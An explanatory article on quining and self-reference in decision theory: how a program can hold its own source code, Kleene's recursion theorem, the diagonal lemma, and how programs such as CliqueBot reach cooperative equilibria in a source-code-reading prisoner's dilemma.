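# Quining: how an agent can use its own source code to find copies of itself and coordinate with them

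## Why would an agent need to find itself in the world?

Quining is a way of writing a program so that it has its own source code, the text of the program, available as data. Researchers in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options, use quining for agents whose world may contain copies of them. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, and in most of this literature it is a program. The agent compares its own code with the programs in its model of the world. If it finds a match, it concludes that the match will act as it does, and it takes this into account when choosing.

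Suppose a program runs on two machines at once. Each machine must send one of two moves to a referee, and each machine's payoff depends on both moves. The program has a full description of the situation in memory: the number of machines, the text of the program on each, and the rule for the payoffs. From this description it can work out that both machines run the same text and will therefore send the same move. But the description doesn't mark either machine as the one doing this reasoning, so without its own text to compare with the other two, the program can't use this fact to choose a move. With its own text, it can find that both machines match. It still can't tell which of the two it is running on, but it doesn't need to know that to choose a move.

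Much of the standard theory of rational choice avoids this problem by placing the agent outside the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their own environment, illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can therefore treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels, and he never has to work out which object in the game is him. Emmy lives in the world she acts on, with no controller separating her from it. Because she is smaller than her environment, it may contain other copies of her. The survey describes two robots, Emmy Model 1 and Emmy Model 2, with the same source code and the same experiences. Whether Model 1 should act as though her decision steers both depends, according to the survey, on where one draws the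 boundary around "yourself".

### The prisoner's dilemma

The question has practical consequences in the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later gave the game its name and the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without first seeing the other's move. Each cell of the table lists machine A's payoff first and machine B's second.

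| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns A exactly 1 more in both cases, so A can choose it without forming any opinion about B. Game theorists say that defection *strictly dominates* cooperation. B faces the same choice, so two players who follow dominance both defect and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

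The exact payoffs vary between sources, but the dilemma depends only on their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* writes this order as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R is the reward for joint cooperation, P is the punishment for joint defection, and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. The payoffs here are 4 > 3 > 1 > 0.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of moves in which no player can gain by changing only its own move. Joint defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Joint cooperation is not, because a player who switches to defection rises from 3 to 4. When only one player defects, the cooperator can move from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Joint defection is therefore the only equilibrium. The definition only covers changes by one player at a time. When both machines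 run the same program on the same input, a change in the program's output changes both moves.

### Source code, function and instance

The phrase "the same program" is ambiguous, and the argument about the two machines depends on which meaning is intended. One program might test whether a number is even by dividing it by two and checking the remainder, while another looks only at the last digit. Their source code differs, but they compute the same *function* because they return the same answer for every input. If the first program runs on two machines, there are two *instances* of the same source code, each with its own input and working memory. They return different answers if one receives a 6 and the other a 7.

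Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out these relations in symbols. An agent has source code S and an input X, which stands for all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output Y. Any larger program that calls S on X will receive Y. If a different subroutine S′ always returns what S returns, the output of S also determines what happens in programs that call S′ but never call S. Dai calls the effects on programs that call S computational consequences of the choice. The effects through S′ belong to a wider class, which he calls logical consequences.

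A copy of an agent is another running instance of exactly the same source code. A program with different source code but the same outputs is functionally equivalent to the agent, but not a copy. A computer can check for a copy by comparing the two source codes character by character, but it has to reason about what the programs do to establish functional equivalence.

Copies of a program return the same output when they receive the same input, as long as the program draws no random numbers and the hardware works. The two machines have the same input because each holds the same description and nothing else, and the two Emmys do because they have had the same experiences.

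### Playing against a twin

Philosophers discuss the same situation with people in place of programs. Suppose the other prisoner is an exact replica of you and will necessarily do what you do. Some argue that you should cooperate, because you will either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each. Others argue that you should defect, because you cannot affect what your replica does and you get more by defecting whatever it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that each view still has committed defenders.

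*Causal decision theory* recommends defection because it evaluates an act only by its effects, not by what the act is a sign of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* considers a dilemma between psychological twins and concludes that cooperating is "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign about the other player but does not affect what they do.

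Under the payoffs above, evidential and causal decision theory recommend different moves. *Evidential* decision theory treats your move as evidence about the twin's. If *q* is the probability that the twin's move matches yours, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*. Cooperating is better when *q* exceeds two thirds, and with an exact replica it is worth 3 while defecting is worth 1. Causal decision theory starts from *r*, the probability that the twin cooperates, and holds it fixed whichever move you consider. Cooperating is then worth 3*r* and defecting is worth 4*r* + (1 − *r*), or 3*r* + 1, so defecting is better by 1 for every value of *r*. Making the twins more alike, even perfectly alike, does not change this result, because *r* is still held fixed.

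Hofstadter (1985) argued for cooperation in *Metamagical Themas*. He held that if reasoning alone determines a move, it determines the same move for every rational player in the same position. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. A player who sees this only has to ask which shared move gives the higher payoff. Hofstadter called players *superrational* if they reason in this way and also count on one another to do so. He considered whether such players might do better by randomizing, and found that they would not. With the payoffs in the table, two players who each cooperate with probability *p* have an expected payoff of 1 + 2*p* each, which is highest when *p* = 1.

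He had also tried the game on twenty friends. Each sent in a single move, which counted against all nineteen others, for dollar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in place of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Universal cooperation would have paid everyone $57, and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated received $15 each. Of the cooperators, one had flipped a coin and another did not want a magazine to print his name as a defector. The result does not refute an argument about ideal reasoners, but it suggests that the argument is hard to apply to real people, since each player must be confident that the others will reason in the same way, and most of these did not. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues describe the idea that knowing of similar cognitive aptitudes should be enough for cooperation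 as controversial, "to say the least".

Programs can check instead of relying on that confidence. LaVictoire and his co-authors study players that read each other's source code before they move, and one of the earliest programs in that line of work uses quining to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. A causal decision theorist can accept that the code is the same and still recommend defecting, for the reason just given. So the remaining disagreement is about whether the agent is choosing one machine's move or the output of a program that runs on both machines.

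*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), proposed in Dai's post, takes the second option. A UDT agent chooses the output of its own algorithm and judges each possible output by its consequences in every program where that algorithm occurs. Both machines will produce whichever output it chooses, so the agent compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting. To do this, the agent must be able to tell where its algorithm occurs. *Identity and quining in UDT*, a later forum post that criticizes the theory on this point, describes quining as the usual way for a UDT agent to determine which parts of the universe its decisions affect.

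### Logical uncertainty

An agent that has its own source code still needs to find itself in the world, because having a program's text is different from knowing its output. The agent can't simply read the code, work out what the code will do, and take the answer as a fact about both machines.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire. You know which algorithm it runs, but not what it will output. The input may depend on a coin toss you did not see, in which case thinking will not help and you have to look at the coin. Or the algorithm may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, which you could work out without observing anything more, given enough time and paper. This second kind of uncertainty is *logical uncertainty*, which *Embedded Agency* defines as uncertainty about the consequences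 of your beliefs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, has a version closer to our subject, in which a reasoner knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs.

Standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. In formal logic every statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a reasoner who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Yet someone who has not computed the digit, and knows no shortcut, would reasonably put the chance of a 7 at about 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that assigns such probabilities and improves them as it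 computes for longer, though they describe the result as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

An agent's code and input determine its move, so the move is a logical fact, like a digit of pi. The agent does not know that fact until it has finished deciding.

### The claim for quining

A commenter under *Identity and quining in UDT* described what quining is supposed to achieve. An agent that has its own source code can identify the parts of the world that are copies of it. It then knows something useful about their actions without having to predict its own, because they compute the same function it does. According to the commenter, this knowledge is enough for the agent and its copies to coordinate in various cases.

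The last part is the most ambitious, and it requires more than the other two. Two copies of a program that always defects earn only 1 each. Identical code rules out the two outcomes in which only one machine defects, but whether both cooperate or both defect depends on how the program uses the information that it has a copy.

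## How can a program contain its own source code?

An agent that compares its own source code with the programs around it needs that code as data, stored inside the program. This can be done, though it looks impossible at first because a program's source code includes all the data written into it.

### Why a program cannot just quote itself

This program prints a fixed string:

```python
print("hello")
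```

It is 14 characters long and prints 5. The other 9 are the word `print`, two brackets and two quotation marks, which belong to the program but not to its output. We can put the whole program in quotation marks and print that instead:

```python
print('print("hello")')
```

This prints all 14 characters of the first program, but it is 23 characters long. Adding another layer produces a program that is again longer than its output. In *Quines*, Lynn describes such nesting as always "off by one". No program of *n* characters can contain a word-for-word quotation of all *n*, because the quotation marks alone would make it longer than *n*.

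A program can avoid this by storing only part of its text and computing the rest. Lynn credits the idea to John von Neumann, who designed a machine that builds copies of itself. Its constructor builds whatever a blueprint describes, and its copier duplicates a blueprint without interpreting it. The blueprint describes the constructor and the copier but not itself. To reproduce, the machine builds a new constructor and copier from the blueprint, then duplicates the blueprint and attaches the duplicate to the new machine. The machine uses the blueprint as instructions in the first step and as an object to copy in the second, so the blueprint doesn't need to contain a description of itself.

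### A quine in Python

A *quine* is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from outside. Here is one in two lines:

```python
t = 't = %r\nprint(t %% t)'
print(t % t)
```

The first line stores a *template*, the text of the program with a gap in it. The second line fills the gap and prints the result. In Python, the operator `%` takes a template on its left and the data for the gap on its right, and here both are `t`. Inside the template, `%r` marks the gap, where Python inserts the data in quotation marks, as it would appear in a program. `%%` becomes a single `%`, and `\n` stands for a line break.

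1. Python runs the first line. The variable `t` now holds 20 characters: `t = %r`, a line break, and `print(t %% t)`.
2. On the second line, Python starts to work through the template and copies out `t = `.
3. It reaches `%r` and inserts the data, which gives `'t = %r\nprint(t %% t)'`. The output so far is the first line of the program. The inserted text also contains a `%r`, but Python does not process inserted data again, so the substitution stops here.
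4. It copies the line break and then `print(t %% t)`, with `%%` reduced to `%`. This is the second line of the program.

The output is now the same length as the program. The template has 20 characters. Filling it replaces the 2 characters of `%r` with 23 and drops one `%`, which gives 20 − 2 + 23 − 1 = 40. This is the length of the program without its final line break, which `print` supplies. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025), a mathematical survey of self-reference, includes a Python quine that works the same way and points out that the quine never opens its source file.

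*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) matches the parts of such a quine to parts of von Neumann's machine. The `%r` corresponds to the copier, and the substitution of the string into itself to the constructor. Lynn, writing about a Haskell quine, calls the print statement the constructor. But in both accounts the string appears once in quotation marks and once as working code.

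According to Tychonievich (2012), Hofstadter coined the name "quine" in honour of the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine's work on indirect self-reference. Quine's own example uses the phrase "yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation". Writing the phrase twice, first with quotation marks and then without, produces a sentence that means that it is itself false, although it contains no expression like "this sentence". Philosophers say that the first occurrence *mentions* the phrase and the second *uses* it. The two lines of the Python program are related in the same way.

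### Computing with the code

A program that can print its own text can also keep it in a variable. The following agent stores its source code as `me` and compares an input string with it:

```python
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\ndef agent(x):\n    return 1 if x == me else 0\n'
me = t % t
def agent(x):
    return 1 if x == me else 0
```

The call `agent(x)` returns 1 if `x` is exactly the text of these four lines, including the last line break, and 0 for any other string. In *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, Jones (2013) calls such a program self-recognising. If `x` is an opponent's source code, and 1 means "cooperate" and 0 means "defect", the agent is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

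Every working line of the agent also appears in the template, so a programmer must add each new line in both places. Zhang and colleagues note that this duplication makes self-referential programs fragile. If someone edits the last line and forgets to update the template, the agent still runs, but `me` holds the text of the earlier version.

### The recursion theorem

The agent uses its code in a very simple way, but Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can use its own code in any computable way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions*, he stated and proved this "with little explanation" in a paper on notations for ordinal numbers.

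The *recursion theorem* concerns any computable function *f* that takes two arguments, the code of a program and an input. For every such *f* there is a program *e* such that, for every input *x*,

*e*(*x*) = *f*(*e*, *x*).

The left side runs *e* on *x*, and the right side gives *f* the text of *e* as its first argument. So *f* specifies what to do with a piece of code, and *e* does that with its own code. If *f*(code, *x*) = code, then *e* is a quine. If *f*(code, *x*) is 1 when *x* equals the code and 0 otherwise, then *e* is a self-recognising program like the one above.

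In the lecture notes *Recursion Theorem*, Hadzilacos (2025) explains that the theorem lets programmers write programs as if there were an instruction, "GetSelf", that returns the code of the program containing it. One of his examples is a program that computes factorials. On input 0 it returns 1. On any other input *x* it gets its own code, runs that code on *x* − 1, and multiplies the result by *x*. On input 3 it runs itself on 2, 1 and 0 in turn and returns 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6. This is recursion, and the theorem shows that it is possible even in a language with no built-in way for a program to call itself.

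The proof relies on the fact that a computer can mechanically fix the first argument of a program. Suppose *p* takes two arguments, *a* and *x*. We can fix *a* at 5 by replacing the instruction that reads *a* with one that sets *a* to 5. The result is a program that takes only *x*. If *p* adds its two arguments, the new program adds 5 to its input. Let *s*(*p*, *a*) be the text of the new program, so that running *s*(*p*, *a*) on *x* gives *p*(*a*, *x*). The function *s* is computable because it only edits text. Textbooks call this fact the *s-m-n theorem*.

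With *s* available, the proof takes three steps.

1. Given *f*, write a program *g* with two arguments that computes *g*(*q*, *x*) = *f*(*s*(*q*, *q*), *x*). It treats *q* as the text of a program, fixes the first argument of that program to be *q* itself, and passes the resulting text to *f* along with *x*. Such a program exists because *s* and *f* are both computable.
2. Let *e* = *s*(*g*, *g*). This is *g* with its first argument fixed to be the text of *g*.
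3. Run *e* on *x*. By the definition of *s*, the result is *g*(*g*, *x*). By the definition of *g*, that is *f*(*s*(*g*, *g*), *x*). But *s*(*g*, *g*) is *e*, so the result is *f*(*e*, *x*).

The text of *e* contains the text of *g* in quotation marks, but not its own full text. When *e* runs, it rebuilds its full text from that quotation, as the Python quine does from its template. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) describes writing a quine as carrying out the steps of the theorem by hand, since few languages have a ready-made procedure to do this. Hadzilacos shows that a program can take the code of *f* and return the code of *e*, so such a procedure is possible.

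A program needs little computation to get its own code this way. Jones carries out the construction in a small language without loops or tests, in which every program runs in constant time. Running the code afterwards can take much longer. When researchers used the theorem to compute factorials, *n*! took exponential time because the program ran interpreters nested *n* levels deep. A program that simulates itself may also never finish. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider a program that simulates its own code for at most a fixed number of steps, *T*.

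Many textbooks state the theorem in another form. Any computable procedure that turns every program into a program must turn some program *e* into one that computes the same function as *e*. The two programs need not have the same text. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* gives an example with programs numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a procedure that adds 1 to a program's number. The procedure changes every number, but at least one program computes the same function as the next one in the list.

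### The diagonal lemma

Logicians use the same construction on sentences. They first assign a code number to every formula of arithmetic, so that a statement about numbers can also serve as a statement about formulas. Let α(*y*) be a formula with one open variable, such as "*y* is the code of a sentence that has a proof". The *diagonal lemma* provides a sentence *G* for which arithmetic proves

*G* ↔ α(⌜*G*⌝),

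where ⌜*G*⌝ is the code number of *G*. In words, *G* holds exactly when its own code has the property α.

To build *G*, we define a function *d* that takes the code *n* of a formula with one open variable and returns the code of the sentence obtained by putting the number *n* in place of that variable. Let β(*v*) be the formula "α holds of *d*(*v*)", let *b* be the code of β, and let *G* be the sentence β(*b*). Then *G* amounts to the claim that α holds of *d*(*b*). Since *d*(*b*) is the code of β(*b*), which is *G*, this is the claim that α holds of *G*'s own code.

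In the table, each row applies a text with a gap to itself.

| Construction | Text with a gap | Applied to itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quine | the template *t* | `t % t` | the program's source code |
| Recursion theorem | the program *g* | *s*(*g*, *g*) | the program *e* |
| Diagonal lemma | the formula β | β(*b*), with *b* the code of β | the sentence *G* |

*G* and α(⌜*G*⌝) are different strings of symbols that arithmetic proves equivalent. We can choose any α. If α is "has no proof", then *G* is the sentence from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove. The lemma lets us write proofs about sentences that refer to their own provability, and decision theorists use it to prove that programs with different source code will cooperate.

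### Other ways to get the code

A Python program can read its own source file with one line, `me = open(__file__).read()`. In BASIC, the `LIST` command prints the program that contains it. Lynn considers such methods cheating because the instruction's effect depends on its surroundings. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has no such instruction.

Reading the source code from a file can also fail an agent in practice, because the file may be missing or someone may have edited it since the program started. Two machines could then run the same program on the same description of the world and return different outputs because their disks differ. The argument that copies with the same input act alike then holds only if the input includes the contents of the disk.

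*Machine Self-Reference* describes a more physical kind of reading, in which a robot with a transparent front looks in a mirror and copies its own mechanism onto a board. The copy is outside the robot, so there is no infinite regress of copies within copies.

A program can also get its source code from the interpreter, the software that runs it, because the interpreter always has the program's text. Jones describes a language to which its designers added a constant, `*`, whose value is the text of the running program. They also added an instruction that passes code to the interpreter already running, so that no interpreter has to interpret another. These changes cut the time to compute *n*! from exponential to linear. Jones still finds the design "somewhat inelegant (even hacky)", and every program in the language has the overhead of running through an interpreter.

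Someone can also give the program its source code as an argument, but the program then depends on that person to supply the right text. By the recursion theorem, any program that expects its own text as an argument has a counterpart with the text built in, so being given the text doesn't increase what an agent can compute. Quining has an advantage when one agent compares itself with another. The self-description is part of the source code, so two programs with identical source code also have identical self-descriptions.

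### The code and the running program

A quine contains its own source code, but not the contents of its memory while it runs. In the agent above, `me` includes the characters `x == me` but not the value of `x`, so `me` is the same for every input. In the notation of *Towards a New Decision Theory*, `me` holds the source code S but not the input X.

*Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) uses the recursion theorem to argue that a deterministic system capable of universal computation can hold a complete description of itself. That description is a program's number, so it too leaves out the running state.

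Participants in one forum discussion disagreed about how much the missing state matters. A critic of quining argued that many questions about a system need more than its code. If a neural network fails at some task, for example, the code that defines the neurons and the learning rule probably won't explain why, and one has to look at the trained network in memory. Others replied that any description has to stop at some level, and that a program can read its own variables while it runs. That is true, but a program that saves a snapshot of its memory and then examines it is examining a past state, because the examination changes the memory. A memory of *n* bits also can't hold a separate copy of all *n* bits along with anything else. A deterministic program can also recover its earlier states by simulating itself from the start, if it has a record of its inputs.

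A program's behavior depends on its interpreter as well as its source code. The expression `1/2` gives 0 in Python 2 and 0.5 in Python 3, so the same source code can compute different functions on two machines. A quine's copy of its source code doesn't show which interpreter is running it or what state the hardware is in.

### Checking that the code is one's own

A program can also have its source code in memory without knowing that the code is its own. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) studies idealised machines that can do logic and arithmetic and reflect on what they know. Earlier proofs had shown that such a machine cannot know which program generates its knowledge, but they assumed that the machine knows that everything it knows is true. Alexander drops that assumption and constructs a machine that does know its own code. Everything this machine knows is true, but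 it does not know that.

A quining agent faces a simpler version of the problem. Suppose one character in the earlier agent's template were different, so that the stored text read `return 2 if x == me else 0` while the working line still returned 1. The variable `me` would then hold the text of a different program, and the agent would return 0 when given its real source code as input.

One participant in a forum discussion of UDT asked how an agent that has its code by quining can know that the code is really its own, and added that people have no such access to theirs. Another replied that an agent can compare a text it receives with the code it already has, but must take something on trust. For example, nothing can be done about a trivial program that answers "yes, it's my source code all right" to everything. The first participant then asked a more precise question. Suppose an agent has,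 by quining, the text S as its source code. Can we write the agent so that it answers "yes" if S is correct, but "no" if someone replaces S with S′ and leaves the rest of the agent unchanged? The participant concluded that this seems impossible unless the agent can consult an external "reader oracle" that reads the agent's actual source code back to it.

The conclusion is too strong if taken literally, because a programmer could store the template twice and have the agent check that the two copies agree. This would catch a change to either copy alone. But the check compares only the templates, so if someone edits just the working line, the check still passes and `me` is wrong.

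Software outside the program can read the program's source code. For example, an agent could fetch its source file from disk, which Lynn counts as cheating in a quine, and compare `me` with the file. The agent would then have to trust the file and the software that reads it.

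## How does a program cooperate with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma?

CliqueBot, the self-recognising agent from the previous section, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. To find out whether a player gains by using it, we need a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which programs read each other's source code before they move.

### The program game

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes two programmers who must each decide whether to open some private disk space to the public. Both would rather both share than neither share, but each would most like to keep their own space private while the other shares. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each programmer submits a program instead of choosing a move directly, and a computer runs the two programs to determine the moves.

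A *program game* has three stages.

1. Each player chooses a program without knowing what the other will choose. Neither can change it afterwards.
2. Each program runs with the other program's source code as its input, and returns a move. We write A(B) for the move that program A returns when it reads the text of program B, so the two moves are A(B) and B(A).
3. The players receive the payoffs for those moves from the ordinary table. As before, that means 3 each for joint cooperation, 1 each for joint defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defects.

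Each program reads the other's source code but never receives its output, so the moves are still simultaneous. The players are whoever submits the programs, and their strategies are programs rather than moves. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of programs where neither player can gain by changing only their own program.

A program needs both its own code and its opponent's to compare them. Tennenholtz's programming language has a keyword that stands for the text of the program containing it. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) gives each program both texts as input. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also gives programs their own code, but notes that the same results hold if they receive only the opponent's, because a programmer can use quining to give a program access to its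 own code.

The rules must also cover programs that run forever. Tennenholtz admits only programs without loops, which always halt. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) assume a set of programs in which every program halts when it reads any other. Another option is to count a program that never answers as defecting.

### CliqueBot against every other program

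CliqueBot follows this rule:

```python
if opponent_code == my_code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit CliqueBot, both comparisons succeed, both programs cooperate, and each player earns 3.

Suppose that one player submits a different program, P, while the other keeps CliqueBot. CliqueBot defects because P's text differs from its own. The player who submitted P then gets 0 if P cooperates and 1 if P defects. If P cooperates with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 1 − *p*, which is at most 1. Deviating therefore lowers a player's payoff by at least 2. Since the game is symmetric, this holds for both players, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium.

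A player who deviates cannot get the temptation payoff of 4. To get it, their program would have to defect against CliqueBot while CliqueBot cooperates. But CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and those copies cooperate in return.

The next table shows what happens when players choose among CliqueBot and two programs that ignore their input. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column.

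| | Always cooperate | Always defect | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Always defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| CliqueBot | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

The argument for defecting in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is that, with the other player's move held fixed, defecting always gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating. In the program game, a player can hold the other player's program fixed but not its move, because that program may read the player's code and choose its move accordingly. If a player facing CliqueBot submits "always defect" instead of CliqueBot, the opponent defects instead of cooperating.

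This is an ordinary causal effect, because the player submits a text that CliqueBot later reads and responds to. So a causal decision theorist who expects the other player to submit CliqueBot should submit it too, for a payoff of 3 rather than 1, and so should an evidential decision theorist with the same expectation. The two theories recommended different choices for the twins in the first section because neither twin's choice affected the other's. That difference could return if a program had to decide while running whether to cooperate, but CliqueBot just follows a rule its programmer wrote.

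### Mutual defection is still an equilibrium

If both players submit "always defect", each earns 1. Neither can gain by switching alone, because the opponent's program defects whatever it reads, so the new program earns 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the same holds for any Nash equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomizes. Replacing each move with a program that always makes that move produces a program equilibrium.

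Access to source code therefore makes cooperation a possible equilibrium, but universal defection remains an equilibrium too. One might still argue for CliqueBot from the table above, because it does as well as "always defect" in the first two columns and better in the third. A player who expects to face one of these three programs therefore loses nothing by choosing CliqueBot over "always defect".

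That argument fails when players may submit any program. One could submit a program that cooperates if it reads the text of "always defect" and defects against everything else. Against this program, "always defect" earns 4 and CliqueBot earns 1. Few players would have a reason to submit it, but they could, so CliqueBot is not a safe choice against every opponent.

A more practical difficulty is that both players must submit the same text. If two programmers each write a CliqueBot but format it differently, their programs will defect against each other. The definition of equilibrium requires only that each program be a best reply to the other, so it does not explain how the players came to choose matching files.

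Cooperation has better prospects in a population of programs. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagines a tournament in which every program plays every other program once, and the programs cannot recognise individuals but can read each other's code. His version of CliqueBot is called MIRROR. Each program gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In a tournament with five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, each defector gets 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR gets 2 points against each of the four other MIRRORs and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

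With *k* copies of MIRROR in such a tournament, each scores *k* − 1 points more than each defector, so a single copy has no advantage but two do better than everyone else. Howard argues that a small group of other programs invading a population of MIRRORs would score badly and die out after a few generations. Cooperation can therefore spread and persist if successful programs multiply. This doesn't help two players who meet once and have to choose their programs independently.

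### Why the program compares texts

The policy "I will cooperate if you will" is simpler than CliqueBot, but a rule based on the other player's move doesn't always determine an outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two players each imitate the other. Joint cooperation and joint defection both fit this pair of strategies, so the strategies don't determine which one occurs. If one player instead does the opposite of the other's move, no pair of moves fits both strategies.

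Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, find the same problem in pricing. Suppose two firms each sign a contract to charge a high price if the other does, and to sell at cost otherwise. Both firms could charge the high price, or both could sell at cost, without breaking their contracts, so the contracts don't determine what either firm will earn.

Predicting the opponent's move can also fail. Howard considers a program that simulates its opponent reading the program's own code, then picks the best reply. If the opponent does the same, each simulation contains a simulation of the other, and both programs run forever.

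CliqueBot avoids all of this because it only compares the text of the two programs, which exists before either one starts. The comparison takes at most as many steps as there are characters in the shorter program, plus a check that both end there. But this simple test can't distinguish between programs that aren't exact copies, so CliqueBot has to treat one that would cooperate with it the same way as one that would defect.

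### The folk theorem

Game theorists already knew that selfish players can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that repeats forever, if each player cooperates as long as the opponent does and punishes any defection in later rounds. Results about which payoffs such threats can sustain are called *folk theorems*. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) explain in *Program equilibrium* that this method seems unavailable in a game played only once, since there are no later rounds in which to punish anyone. But programs that read each other's code can punish within the single round, because a deviation is visible in the code before either program moves.

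How effective a punishment can be depends on the punished player's *minimax* payoff. This is the lowest payoff the other players can force on a player who makes the best reply to their strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose player B cooperates with probability *q*. Player A's best reply is to defect, which gives A 4 with probability *q* and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3*q* on average. B minimizes this average by never cooperating, so A's minimax payoff is 1. By symmetry, B's is also 1.

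Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games with any number of players. Each player's strategy can be a fixed move or a set of probabilities for different moves, with each player randomizing independently. If a combination of strategies gives every player an expected payoff of at least that player's minimax payoff, some program equilibrium leads the players to use exactly those strategies.

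In the proof, all the players submit the same text. It lists the agreed strategy for each player, and also, for each player *i*, the strategies with which the others can hold *i* to the minimax payoff. Each running program also has access to its player's number. It then does the following:

1. It compares the other players' texts with its own, one at a time.
2. If player *i*'s text is different, it plays its part in punishing *i* and stops.
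3. If every text matches, it plays the agreed strategy for its own player number.

A player who submits any other program gets at most the minimax payoff, which is no better than the payoff under the agreement. In the simplest case, CliqueBot, the agreed move is cooperation for both players and the punishment is defection.

The agreement can also be lopsided. In our payoff table, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and adds 3 to the other player's payoff. If A cooperates with probability *p* and B with probability *q*, A therefore expects 1 + 3*q* − *p* and B expects 1 + 3*p* − *q*. Suppose both submit this program:

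```python
if opponent_code != my_code:
    defect
elif my_number == 1:
    cooperate
else:
    cooperate with probability 1/2
```

With A as player 1, A always cooperates and B cooperates half the time. A's expected payoff is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 and B's is (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. If the program did not check the other program's text, both players would want to deviate, since defecting would raise A's expected payoff to 2.5 and B's to 4. With the check, the other program defects against any player that deviates, so that player gets at most 1, which is less than even A's 1.5.

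B could demand even more. If B cooperates only a third of the time, A expects exactly 1 and B expects 3⅔. This is the most one-sided agreement that the construction can support, because if B cooperated any less often, A would do better to submit "always defect".

The two programs in this example have identical source code but behave differently. This is consistent with the earlier rule that copies return the same output on the same input, because each program receives a different player number, and B's program also draws a random number.

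The theorem also makes it harder to predict what players will do, since it adds many equilibria to the two we had. B wants both players to submit the text above, while A wants both to submit CliqueBot. If each submits its preferred text, the texts don't match, so both programs defect and both players earn 1.

Tennenholtz's construction proves that every payoff meeting the minimax condition is available in a program equilibrium. He also says that no others are, but Peters and Szentes point out that his construction doesn't rule out equilibria in which someone earns less than the minimax payoff. The two-player prisoner's dilemma has no such equilibria, because a player who submits "always defect" gets at least the minimax payoff of 1 whatever the other program does.

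### Arbitrary programs and contracts

Fortnow drops the restriction to programs without loops and allows any program, but he multiplies a player's payoff by a number slightly below 1 for every step of computation, and gives nothing to a player whose program never answers. A program can then simulate a deviator to determine its move, and choose the reply that lowers the deviator's payoff most.

His players can also coordinate their random choices as though they had watched the same coin toss. Each player writes a random string into their program, and both programs combine the two strings and use the result to look up a pair of moves. The combined string is random if either of the originals is, so neither player can bias it alone. This doesn't enlarge the set of possible expected payoffs in our prisoner's dilemma, where they depend only on the separate probabilities *p* and *q*, but it does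 in many other games.

Fortnow's method works even for a game with no Nash equilibrium. Two players each name an integer, and the larger integer wins $100, or the players split the money if the integers are equal. The game has no equilibrium because, whatever integer one player names, the other can do better by naming a larger one. In the program game, both players can submit a program that names 1 if the opponent's text matches its own, and otherwise simulates the opponent and names an integer one higher. Each player then earns slightly less than $50 after the charge for computing time, and a player who deviates by submitting a different program earns nothing.

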